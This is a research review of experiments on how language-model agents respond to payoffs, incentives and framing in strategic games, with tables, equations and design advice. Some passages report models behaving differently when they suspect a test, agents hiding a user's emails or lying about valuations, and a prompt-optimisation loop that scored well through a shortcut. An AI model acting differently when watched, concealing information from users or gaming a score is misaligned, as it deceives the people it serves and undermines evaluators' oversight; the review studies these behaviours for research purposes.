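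Leaving out a game's name only partly prevents a model from recognising it. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) omitted the names and called the actions A and B, but a model could still identify the games from their payoffs. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) disguised the actions as colours. Qwen 2.5 7B chose blue, the cooperative option, in all 100 rounds, whether or not its partner stayed the same. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. But blue was always the first option, so Qwen may have chosen it for its position or letter rather than because it was cooperative. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) generates new games, which is a more thorough remedy.

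### Suspecting a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, even if it doesn't recognise the experiment. In studies that Bose reviews, reasoning models refused more requests when they thought someone was auditing them, and were up to twice as likely to carry out harmful tasks when they recognised that the situation wasn't real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had so often said it was being tested.

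Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of this awareness inside six open models. They compared each model's internal activity after "You are talking to a real user" and after "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the difference to classify other prompts. At each model's best layer, this measure correctly sorted more than 70% of pairs containing one real user's message and one question from an honesty test. Some of this accuracy may reflect differences in topic or style between the two kinds of prompt.

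At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers did. But when the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side, its answers generally became more likely to mention a test. A model can therefore carry information about being in a test without writing about it.

*GT-HarmBench* used a separate model to check the reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour. It found such signs in only 0.34% of cases, and in no more than 2% for any one model. This is good evidence that the models rarely wrote about being tested, but it doesn't rule out that recognising a test influenced them without appearing in their written reasoning.

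An apparent framing effect could also arise because a model treats only one version of a game as a test. A bare table of payoffs looks more like an exam question than a story about two banks does, and the model may behave differently for that reason.

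## Stated incentives and incentives built into the task

Participants in economic experiments usually keep the money they earn. For a language model, a payoff of 10 cents or 10 points is only text in the prompt, like the frame. We therefore have to ask what could count as an incentive for an agent before we ask whether it follows its incentives.

Economists pay participants so that they know what the participants want. Vernon Smith set out the reasoning in 1976 and called the method induced value. If an experimenter promises to pay buyers $5 for each plastic token they bring her at the end, each buyer has a reason to pay up to $5 for one, whatever they think of plastic tokens. This works if people want more money, if their choices determine how much they get, and if the amounts outweigh boredom or a wish to please the experimenter. In a prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter only partly controls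 what players want, because they may also care about the other player's money.

Researchers have no established equivalent of money for language models, so they usually tell the model what to aim for instead. Lorè and Heydari, for instance, asked every model to aim for the highest possible score. If a model then picks the highest payoff, the experiment shows that it can compare payoffs and follow instructions, but not what it would do with the same payoffs if nobody had told it to maximise them. That result is relevant to a company that orders its purchasing agent to minimise costs. A company whose prompt merely lists some prices needs to know how the agent acts without such an order.

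Incentives can also be verbal or binding. A verbal incentive is a reward or penalty that the prompt mentions but that has no effect on the task's score, while a binding incentive affects the score or the outcome of the task. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that an agent that maximises its expected payoff will choose the same action under two incentive schemes if both offer the same actions with the same payoffs. A promised bonus that never arrives can therefore affect such an agent's choice only by changing what it believes.

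But a model that answers a single prompt can't find out whether a promised bonus will be paid, so the same text produces the same distribution of answers either way. A real incentive can affect such a model only if the prompt describes it. It can also affect a longer-running agent through consequences that the agent meets later.

### When helping stops paying

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game around a problem that the economist Bengt Holmström analysed in 1982. Members of a team bear the full burden of their own effort but get only a share of what it adds to the team's output, so they may hold back effort that would benefit the team overall.

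In the game, each of two agents must eventually pick one of several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can't discover its own unsafe option. It can pay for a query that reveals its partner's unsafe option and then post a warning, or it can skip the query and earn a reward by answering an easy question of its own. The team succeeds only if both agents end up with the best safe option.

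In the most controlled version, a script fixes what the partner does. The agent will make the right final choice whatever it does now, and the team will succeed if and only if the agent queries. Let c be the cost of the query. Team success is worth 1 point in total, of which the agent gets a share s and the partner gets the rest. The agent also earns 0.15 for its own correct final choice and 0.35 for answering the easy question. Its payoffs are

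query: 0.15 + s − c

answer the easy question: 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50.

Querying pays the agent only if

s > 0.35 + c.

The partner gains from the query too. It gets 0.15 for a correct final choice and 1 − s from the team's success. Adding the two agents' gains gives

(s − 0.35 − c) + (1.15 − s) = 0.80 − c,

which doesn't depend on s. Malenfant varied c from 0 to 0.40, so the query always benefited the pair. If c = 0.10 and s = 0.40, for example, an agent that queries loses 0.05 and its partner gains 0.75.

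Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of cost and share, with 45 decisions for each. A model's actual cutoff was the share at which it queried half the time. The table's second column gives the average distance between the actual and predicted cutoffs, and the other columns show how often the model queried.

| Model | Error in cutoff | Query pays 0.05 less | Query pays the same | Query pays 0.05 more | All cases where it pays less |
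|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | no cutoff | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | no cutoff | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol and Nemotron went from never querying to almost always querying as soon as querying was worthwhile. Their small errors mostly reflect how they broke exact ties. Malenfant tested shares 0.05 apart around the cutoff and drew a straight line between the results, which makes a model that queries at a tie appear to switch slightly early and one that doesn't appear to switch slightly late.

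The task was also easy. The prompt displayed both payoffs already worked out and made the agent's private payoff its objective, so to follow the cutoff, the agent only had to see that 0.50 is more than 0.45 and choose the larger payoff. This is good evidence that some recent models can follow an explicit private incentive precisely. It doesn't show whether Sol and Nemotron would ignore their partner's interests if the prompt hadn't set that objective.

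Fable and Muse read the payoffs correctly. On separate questions about which action paid more, four of the five models were always right, and Nemotron was right 99.7% of the time. When asked for a short reason, Fable wrote that the easy question paid 0.05 more but that it would not "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Malenfant treats such statements as descriptions of a decision rule rather than evidence of what caused the choice, but here they fit the behaviour closely.

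Could Fable simply have put a weight α on its partner's payoff, like an altruistic player in the Swedish game? It should then query if

α > (0.35 + c − s) / (1.15 − s).

With c = 0.10 and s = 0.40, a weight of α = 0.07 is enough. The required weight is highest when c = 0.40 and the agent gets no share, where α has to be above 0.65. Fable's behaviour is therefore consistent with a fairly strong concern for its partner, but it is equally consistent with a rule against allowing unsafe choices regardless of the payoffs.

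Claude Opus 4.8's choices don't fit a fixed weight. It queried in 46.3% of all cases where querying lowered its payoff, but in only 14.8% of those where the loss was 0.05, so it was more willing to help when it lost more by helping. Malenfant interprets this to mean that Opus usually followed its private payoff near the cutoff and put safety first more often when the conflict was larger.

The word "unsafe" may explain part of this. In the game, the unsafe option does no harm beyond the lost points, but models learn in training to take safety seriously. Malenfant measured payoff-sensitivity under only one description. Renaming the unsafe option "the blue option" would leave every payoff the same, so if Fable then followed the cutoff, we would know it had been responding to the word.

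### Without the scripted partner

Malenfant also let the models play the whole game, including the warnings and the final choices, with equal shares and no script. If the agents pass on and use warnings correctly, each gets 0.65 − c when both query and 0.35 when neither does. If only one queries, that agent gets −c and the other gets 0.50.

Changing c therefore changes the type of game, even though the rest of the prompt stays the same. Below 0.15 it is a Stag Hunt. Between 0.15 and 0.30 it is a prisoner's dilemma, where querying is the cooperative action. Above 0.30, both agents do better if neither queries. What a selfish player should do changes at 0.15, and what is best for the pair changes at 0.30. The table shows how often each model queried.

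| Model | c = 0.10 | c = 0.15 | c = 0.30 | c = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.9% | 70.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 86.7% | 45.6% | 13.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 38.9% | 35.6% | 20.0% | 24.4% |
| Fable 5 | 26.7% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 0% |

A selfish player should stop querying by c = 0.15, but Sol queried almost as often there. It switched away from querying near c = 0.30, where querying stops being best for the pair. Yet in the scripted version, Sol never gave up 0.05 points to earn its partner several times as much. It probably pursued whichever payoff the prompt presented, so neither version alone is enough to call Sol selfish or cooperative.

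Fable went the other way, querying in 99% of all scripted decisions but in only about a quarter of live ones at a cost of 0.10. Doubt about whether the partner would query could explain part of this, because at that cost a selfish agent should query only if its partner is more than 90% likely to do so too. But Fable's stated aim was to protect the partner from an unsafe choice, which a warning can do whether or not the partner queries. A model's response to a cost in one version of a game can therefore be a poor guide to its response in another, even when the rules and rewards are nearly the same.

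As the cost of querying rose, Muse increasingly gave answers that broke the required format, so some of the fall in querying was not a decision to do something else. Muse earned nothing from the easy question at any query cost.

A score can also change a model's behaviour from outside the prompt, without any agent pursuing the reward. Malenfant used a program that rewrites a model's instructions over many rounds and keeps the versions that score higher, with the score rewarding correct final choices. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its querying fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The new instructions told Muse to avoid the option with the highest value, so it could choose correctly without paying for help. Removing the pattern cut success to 12.5%, and reversing it cut success to zero.

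### A penalty in the rules and a metric in the prompt

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) compared frames with incentives in six tasks where misleading others can help an agent. They ran 13,590 scenarios on six models. The frame had five levels, from a ban on manipulation to open permission, and the incentive had three, from none to high. They also varied how hard it was to succeed by manipulating.

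Their bargaining task has a binding incentive. Two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to the valuations they state. If their true valuations are 1 and 100, the first agent gets about 1 token if it is honest, but 50 if it also claims a valuation of 100. The researchers subtract a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 from the payoff of an agent that misstates its valuation. They chose 80 so that lying would break even in the most tempting cases, and 250 so that lying would never leave the agent better off.

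In the other tasks, the incentives exist only as text. For instance, a sales agent reads either that nobody tracks its performance or that it earns 10 or 100 points per sale. The points have no effect on anything. The table shows how much manipulation changed with the frame and with the incentive.

| Task | What counted as manipulation | Frame slope | Incentive slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating a valuation by more than 10% | 0.112 | 0.250 |
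| Village Commons | Keeping tokens instead of contributing them | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Inbox Triage | Hiding emails on one topic from the user | 0.104 | 0.079 |
| Committee | Overrating a candidate with ties to the agent | 0.327 | 0.181 |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers to a buyer | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Debate | Persuading jurors of a false claim | 0.007 | 0.014 |

A slope measures how much behaviour changes along the ordered levels of a frame or incentive. Each figure is the average size of the slope across the six models, regardless of direction, so chance variation alone would put it above zero. The figures can be compared within a row but not between tasks, because the tasks use different measures. In Sales, Debate and Committee, task difficulty changed behaviour more than either the frame or the incentive did.

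Bargaining is the only task in which the incentive clearly had a larger effect than the frame. Zaman and colleagues concluded that incentives stated in words have no effect on an agent's behaviour, and that changing it requires changing the agent's reward or the structure of the task. They then designed a new test, Inbox Triage, and registered their predictions before running it.

In this task, an agent sorts 20 emails for a product manager called Alex. The prompt includes a hint that the company would prefer less attention to one topic, such as billing complaints. Under the strongest frame, the agent has permission to archive or hide messages on that topic. Under the strongest incentive, the agent's stated performance metric is the share of Alex's attention spent on core work, and messages on the topic count against it. The researchers predicted an average incentive slope below 0.10, and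 it was 0.079.

The prediction held on average, but the models differed greatly. The next table compares the effect of the verbal incentive with the effects of the frame in the same task and of the penalty in Bargaining. The Bargaining figures for Gemini and Grok are estimates from the published range, ranking and average.

| Model | Inbox Triage: frame | Inbox Triage: verbal incentive | Bargaining: penalty |
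|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.341 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.210 | 0.203 | about 0.40 |
| Grok 4 | 0.166 | 0.187 | about 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.153 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.087 | 0.042 | 0.346 |

(The researchers' technical appendix lists the software names of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 for the models they call GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so these rows may describe older models.)

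Gemini and Grok responded to the verbal incentive about as much as they did to the frame. Claude and GPT-5.5 hid almost nothing under any wording, so including them lowers the average but provides little evidence about incentives. The result supports the narrower claim that a sentence about performance had little effect on most of these models in this task.

The Committee task is a further problem for the general claim. Zaman and colleagues count its incentive as binding because one candidate wins and the others lose. But they classify it as verbal in their own list of wordings, where it consists of sentences such as "You earn points if your affiliated candidate ranks in the top". The scoring is the same at every level. If the incentive is verbal, then a purely verbal incentive had a substantial effect in this task. One possible reason is that the sentence gave the agent a new goal. The agent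 already knew from its prompt that it was tied to one candidate, and now it learned that it should try to make that candidate win. In Village Commons, an agent that reads about a bonus for its final token balance learns little about what to aim for, since the game is already about tokens.

The comparison between binding and verbal incentives also uses different tasks. Bargaining has a numerical penalty that discourages lying, while the other tasks have vague rewards that encourage manipulation. The models learned about the penalty from the prompt and stated their valuations before it could take effect. They would have behaved the same if the researchers had kept the text but secretly never subtracted the penalty, so these results can't show that models respond to real consequences and ignore words. The results suggest that models respond more to a number in the rules that changes the best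 action than to a general remark about how someone measures their performance. To test this directly, an experimenter could add a fixed penalty for each hidden email to the rules of Inbox Triage and compare its effect with that of the existing remark.

Even a penalty stated as a number in the rules doesn't always change a model's behaviour. When the penalty reached 250, five of the six models almost stopped lying, but Llama's behaviour barely changed. Llama had little room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. It lied in 9.5% of cases overall and Claude in 11.9%, yet Claude's response to the penalty was seven times as large. Llama was the only model in the group that didn't reason before answering, and Zaman and colleagues think it never weighed the penalty against the gain. With only one such model, they can't tell whether the lack of reasoning was the cause.

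### Offers of pay

A more familiar verbal incentive is a promise of money for good work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested this on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used eight tasks that economists give people to measure effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and copying distorted text. One prompt offered a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer, and another stated that there was no payment. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each prompt.

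The models were right 68.6% of the time with the bonus and 68.1% without it. When the prompt told them to act as human participants, they were right 68.6% of the time with or without the bonus. With 3,680 answers per condition, an average effect of more than about 3 percentage points is unlikely. Accuracy rose with the bonus for some models and tasks and fell for others, with no clear pattern.

This null result is convincing, but the bonus had little to add. Every prompt already asked the model to solve the tasks "as accurately as possible", and the models gave up nothing by trying harder. A person who counts zeros gets tired and would rather do something else, and pay compensates for that. An agent in Malenfant's game, by contrast, had to give up one payoff to get another, so the numbers could affect its choice even though it had no use for the points. A bonus might therefore still affect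 a choice between two actions, even though it didn't improve arithmetic.

Some tasks also left little room for improvement. The models solved every addition problem in the basic version of the experiment, where the prompt mentioned neither pay nor human participants. Lack of ability, rather than lack of effort, may have limited them on other tasks, such as 6 × 6 Sudoku, where their average accuracy was 25%.

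Belotti and colleagues go further and argue that language models have no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computational process. This isn't quite right for reasoning models, which can vary how long they reason before they answer. The researchers set the reasoning effort to "high" where they could and limited each response to 2,048 tokens, so models had little room to reason for longer. A better test of effort would remove the request for maximum accuracy, let the models decide how long to reason, and measure whether a bonus makes them reason for longer.

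### More resources or more motivation

Su compared persuasive wording with a change in what the agent had to work with. The experiment, published in November 2026, used sixty tasks with answers that a program could check. The tasks were split evenly among scheduling meetings, combining data from tables, answering questions about documents and planning dependent steps. Half of the runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half added a message about competition and a bonus, including the warning that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success".

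Su crossed the two wordings with two ways of allocating resources. Under the fixed allocation, a small DeepSeek model had one attempt and 1,200 tokens for thinking. Under the richer allocation, the more valuable tasks went to a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3,000 tokens. Every task also got an outside check and, if the first answer was wrong, a second attempt with feedback. The table shows the share of tasks solved, and each cell covers all sixty tasks.

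| | Neutral wording | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allocation | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Richer allocation | 100% | 100% |

Under the fixed allocation, the number of solved tasks fell from 54 to 52 with the persuasive message, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). The richer allocation raised success under both the neutral wording (p = 0.032) and the persuasive wording (p = 0.008). Under the neutral wording, it cost 4.8 times as much as the fixed allocation, assuming, as Su does, that the stronger model costs four times as much per token.

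The experiment had little chance of detecting a modest benefit from the persuasive message. Su reports perfect results in three of the four groups of tasks, so only the fifteen scheduling tasks left room for improvement, and the small model solved nine of those under the neutral wording. As in the study by Belotti and colleagues, the agent also already had a clear task and no reason to do it badly.

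The experiment compares words with greater ability, though Su interprets it as comparing words with a real incentive. The richer allocation used a different model on most tasks, gave the agent more room to think and let it correct its mistakes. We would expect these changes to help even an agent that didn't care about rewards. The agent also didn't have to earn the extra resources by performing well on earlier tasks, so it had no opportunity to change its behaviour to get them. Su acknowledges that "we cannot pay a language model" and that the experiment doesn't test the full scheme of pay and promotion that the paper proposes. A separate simulation did test that scheme, with good results, but Su had programmed its agents to respond to rewards.

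Resources could still serve as a binding incentive in a different experiment. Extra attempts or a larger budget can help an agent with almost any goal a prompt gives it, so they are closer to money than a promise of dollars is. To test whether an agent will work for them, an experimenter would keep the model, the budget and the number of attempts fixed on the current task. The experimenter would then promise more resources on later tasks if the agent does extra work, such as checking a colleague's figures. Some agents would get the promised resources and others wouldn't, and all of them would see a record of past results. If both groups kept checking, they would be responding to the request or to the words of the promise. If only the agents that got the resources kept checking, the consequences would have affected their behavior.

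## Measuring payoff-sensitivity and framing-sensitivity separately

Most experiments so far have focused on either the payoffs or the description. Malenfant, for example, varied a cost under a single description, while Robinson and Burden generated thousands of stories from a single table of payoffs. To compare the two influences on one agent, an experimenter needs a factorial design, which pairs every set of payoffs with every description.

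Lorè and Heydari used a factorial design, but their "friends" prompt changed the players' goals, C always came before D, and each setting had only one wording. A better test would keep the factorial design and fix these problems.

### Building the test

The experimenter first chooses payoffs for games with different best actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma and Prisoner's Delight. Each type of game should also appear with several sets of payoffs, so that the gain from defecting varies in size.

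Some of the games should be unfamiliar, since a model may remember the standard answer to a famous one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* used random payoffs between 0 and 10, such as 4.2 and 8.9. To keep a cooperative action in the game, an experimenter can discard any random table in which mutual cooperation gives a lower payoff than mutual defection.

Each description of the game should leave the number of rounds and both players' goals unchanged. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two example prompts for the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The first names the game and calls the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The second describes an interaction with another participant, whom the agent can treat fairly or "exploit". Both give the agent the same goal of maximising its total points, but the name of the game, the setting and the action names all change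 together, and only the first prompt could cue the model to recall textbook accounts of the game. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that moralised wording of this kind increased cooperation. To find out which change was responsible, an experimenter would have to make the changes one at a time.

An abstract version with only the rules and payoffs provides a baseline. If an agent cooperates 50% of the time in a story about executives and 80% in one about friends, the baseline shows whether the friends story raised cooperation or the executives story lowered it. The baseline still has some framing of its own, because a bare payoff table can lead a model to respond as it would to an economics exercise.

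The experimenter should also randomise the actions' names and order separately. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* reports that changing the order of the options changed how often models chose each one. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, models instead favoured the letter A wherever it appeared. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, A was always the cooperative action and always came first, and the payoffs were always in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether this affected their results. A program can randomise the names, the order of the actions and the order of the payoffs for each run, then translate the answer back into cooperation or defection.

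Layout and length can also affect a model's response. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* separates these effects from the story's by presenting each version of its hospital game as ordinary prose, reworded prose, bullet points and a table. Another condition lengthens the prompt with neutral padding that adds no relevant information. A model that responds to the hospitals' arrangement but not to the bullet points is responding to the meaning of the description.

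The experimenter then has to check that the model understands the game. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published experiments on language models and found that nearly all left out comprehension questions. Useful questions include what the agent earns in each outcome, which action earns more against each possible move, and whether anyone outside the game gains or loses. It is best to ask separate copies of the model, because answering could draw the model's attention to the payoffs. The experimenter shouldn't simply drop the prompts that models misread, since a frame may work partly by making the payoffs harder to follow.

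Even a change in payoffs can change the story a model infers. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that a model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 may assume that competitors' prices have risen too. Researchers can use the comprehension questions to check for such assumptions and the prompt to rule them out.

Finally, each frame needs many wordings. A language model can write them, as in Robinson and Burden's experiment, but someone has to check that each wording preserves the payoffs. It helps to write them in pairs, one for each frame, that differ only in the words that define the frame, so that any other quirk of a wording affects both frames.

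A test with 12 payoff tables, three descriptions (executives, friends and abstract) and 20 wordings of each description would have 720 combinations. Five runs of each would produce 3,600 choices, fewer than the 6,000 that Lorè and Heydari collected from each model.

The records also need checking. Only four of the twelve experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how many answers were unusable. If a model refuses more often under one frame than another, leaving out the refusals can create or hide a framing effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* used a program that blocked the analysis until every combination had the planned number of games and the recorded payoffs matched the intended stakes.

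### An equation for the choice

With these data, the experimenter can estimate both sensitivities from one equation:

logit Pr(cooperate) = α + βΔu + γF + δFΔu.

As before, logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the odds of cooperating. F is 0 for executives and 1 for friends, and Δu is how many more points the agent can expect from cooperating than from defecting. (The abstract version would need a second marker like F.)

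- α is the agent's general tendency to cooperate among executives. It has nothing to do with the weight on another person's money that α stood for in the Swedish game.
- β is its payoff-sensitivity among executives. Each extra point of Δu multiplies the odds of cooperating by e^β.
- γ is the effect of the friends frame when cooperating and defecting are worth the same.
- δ is the interaction. Payoff-sensitivity among friends is β + δ, and the effect of the friends frame in a particular game is γ + δΔu.

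If an agent responds to neither the payoffs nor the frame, β, γ and δ are all zero. If it responds to the payoffs among executives but not among friends, δ = −β.

To calculate Δu, let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 10, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2, cooperating earns 5 points with probability q and 2 points otherwise. Defecting earns 10 or 3. So

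Δu = [5q + 2(1 − q)] − [10q + 3(1 − q)] = (2 + 3q) − (3 + 7q) = −(1 + 4q).

This is negative for every q because defection dominates. The same calculation for Lorè and Heydari's other games gives the following values.

| Game | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Δu | Δu if q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 + 3q | 3 + 7q | −(1 + 4q) | −3 |
| Snowdrift | 3 + 2q | 2 + 8q | 1 − 6q | −2 |
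| Stag Hunt | 2 + 8q | 3 + 2q | 6q − 1 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 3 + 7q | 2 + 3q | 1 + 4q | 3 |

Working out Δu can also reveal weaknesses in a design. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) labels the actions GREEN and BROWN to make the prisoner's dilemma harder to recognise. Two GREEN players earn 7 each, a BROWN player paired with a GREEN player earns 10, and all other payoffs are zero, so Δu = −3q against each neighbour. An agent that expects its neighbours to choose BROWN expects to earn nothing from either action, so its choice is weak evidence of its payoff-sensitivity.

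### When the frame changes expectations

The table's last column assumes that q is 1/2 under every description. But calling the other player a friend may affect Δu by changing q, which is the belief route.

Suppose the word "friend" raises q from 0.2 to 0.9. In Stag Hunt, Δu rises from 0.2 to 4.4, so an agent that only wants points has a much stronger reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, Δu falls from −1.8 to −4.6, because the agent gains more by defecting when its friend is more likely to cooperate.

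A friendly frame therefore can't raise cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma through beliefs alone if the agent cares only about its own points, but it can if the agent has other concerns. If the agent feels as bad about exploiting a cooperator as about losing 6 points, for example, then Δu = 2q − 1. The same change in q then raises Δu from −0.6 to 0.8, making cooperation the better choice.

If an experimenter assumes that q is always 1/2, any effect of the frame through q ends up in the estimates of γ and δ. Those estimates would then look like evidence for the preference route even if the frame had only changed what the agent expected.

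One solution is to tell the agent what move the other player has already made. If the other player cooperated, q is 1 and Δu in the prisoner's dilemma is −5 under either frame; if they defected, Δu is −1. Any remaining difference between frames can't come from different predictions of that move, but it could still come from different views of what kind of player made it.

The experimenter can also have a random device choose the other player's move with a stated probability. In Stag Hunt, changing that probability from 10% to 90% changes Δu from −0.4 to 4.4. This reverses the best action for an agent that wants points, without changing the payoff table or the frame.

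*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses the prompt to give agents favourable beliefs in repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt specifies sustained cooperation, with three rounds of retaliation and forgiveness if someone exploits it. The researchers present this as a test of whether a model can carry out a cooperative plan once it has reason to expect cooperation. It would be a poor measure of framing because the prompt supplies the plan as well as the belief. A bare statement about the other player's move would be better for that purpose.

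The other solution is to ask the model for q under each frame and use its answers to calculate Δu. But the stated q may be inaccurate, and the model may not act on it.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* provides evidence of both. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read an open model's estimate of its opponent's strategy from its internal activity, and these estimates were more accurate than the ones the model stated. Choosing the best reply to them would have raised the model's payoff in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, though its internal estimates were accurate enough to achieve nearly all of it. An agent can therefore have an accurate q and a low β. The gap largely closed for the newer GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions, but not in games with three.

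When the researchers put these estimates into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably. That is another reason to ask one copy of a model for q and have a different copy play.

With reasoning models, an experimenter can also look for beliefs in the written reasoning. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that in most of the repeated games it studied, the model's belief about its opponent was correlated with its choice. Against an opponent playing Tit-for-Tat, the model misjudged the opponent in almost half of the rounds, but it learned to reciprocate when it judged the opponent correctly. This correlation doesn't prove that the belief caused the choice, since a model inclined to cooperate might also write optimistically about its opponent. Fixing the other player's move is a better test of whether beliefs cause choices.

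### Two games and two frames

The simplest factorial test has two games and two frames. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the GPT-4 cooperation rates below from Lorè and Heydari's charts.

| | Executives | Friends | Effect of the friends frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 98.7% | +98.7 points |
| Prisoner's Delight | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| **Effect of changing the payoffs** | +100 points | +1.3 points | |

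Changing the payoffs raises GPT-4's cooperation by 100 points among executives and 1.3 points among friends, an average of about 51 points. Changing the frame raises it by 98.7 points in one game and 0 in the other, an average of about 49 points. The effect of each change depends on the other, so the similar averages are poor evidence that GPT-4 gives payoffs and frame roughly equal weight. The interaction is the difference between the two payoff effects, 1.3 − 100 = −98.7 points, which is about as large as either effect can be.

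GPT-3.5 has a very different pattern.

| | Executives | Friends | Effect of the friends frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8.7% | 32.3% | +23.7 points |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19.0% | 43.3% | +24.3 points |
| **Effect of changing the payoffs** | +10.3 points | +11.0 points | |

For GPT-3.5, the two effects nearly add. Adding 10.3 points for the payoffs and 23.7 for the frame to the starting 8.7% gives 42.7%, close to the actual 43.3%. The averages of 11 points for the payoffs and 24 for the frame are therefore a fair summary. The same sum for GPT-4 would give 198.7%, so its effects do not simply add.

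However, whether effects add can depend on the scale. The equation uses odds, and changing the payoffs multiplied GPT-3.5's odds of cooperating by about 2.5 among executives and 1.6 among friends. This is some interaction on the odds scale, though with 300 runs per cell the difference could easily be chance. An experimenter should therefore report the four rates as well as the coefficients.

GPT-4's results also have a ceiling problem. It already cooperated in every run of Prisoner's Delight among executives, so the friends frame could not raise cooperation. It also nearly always cooperated among friends, so we can't tell whether it was ignoring the payoffs or the temptation to defect was too small. A prisoner's dilemma with T = 100 instead of 10 would help, since defecting would then earn 48 points more than cooperating at q = 1/2. If GPT-4 still cooperated with a friend, that would be much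 better evidence that it was ignoring the payoffs.

### A score for robustness

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues measure framing-sensitivity with a single score. It is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Let p and r be an agent's distributions over the actions under two descriptions of the same game, and let m be their average. Then

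D(p, r) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ r ln(r/m),

where each sum runs over the actions and an action with probability 0 adds nothing. With two descriptions, the robustness score is

robustness = 1 − D(p, r)/ln 2.

D is at most ln 2, about 0.693, so the score runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 when the agent behaves identically under both descriptions, and 0 when it always cooperates under one and always defects under the other. D/ln 2 measures how much a single choice reveals about which description the agent read.

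In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperates with probability 0 among executives and 0.987 among friends, and defects with probability 1 and 0.013. Averaged over the two settings, the probabilities are 0.493 for cooperating and 0.507 for defecting. The two sums are 0.680 and 0.635, so D is about 0.658 and the score is 1 − 0.658/0.693, or about 0.05. For GPT-3.5, D is 0.045 and the score is about 0.935.

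GPT-3.5 is more robust by this measure, but it isn't the better player. An agent that defects whatever the payoffs would get a perfect score of 1, and so would one that flips a coin. The score only compares descriptions of the same game, so it doesn't measure whether the agent responds when the game changes.

An experimenter can measure payoff-sensitivity by calculating D/ln 2 between two games under the same frame. In the executives frame, the value between the prisoner's dilemma and Prisoner's Delight is 1 for GPT-4, the largest possible, and about 0.02 for GPT-3.5. An agent that follows only its payoffs would have a robustness score of 1 and a large difference between these games. GPT-3.5 has a high robustness score mainly because neither the frame nor the payoffs change its behaviour much.

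The score can mislead in other ways. A 10-point rise in cooperation lowers it by about 0.05 if the rise is from 0% to 10%, but by less than 0.01 if it is from 45% to 55%. With more than two descriptions, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use the pair that differs most. Adding descriptions can therefore lower a model's score but never raise it, and scores from tests with different numbers of descriptions aren't comparable. Averaging over games can also hide differences between them. GPT-4's average over the four games is about 0.50, but its scores are close to 0 in two games and above 0.9 in the other two.

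### Rates of 0% and 100%

GPT-4 never cooperated in 300 runs of the prisoner's dilemma set among executives. The logit of 0 is minus infinity, so the equation can't be fitted to this rate directly. The true rate may also be above 0, since an agent that cooperates 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 300 runs.

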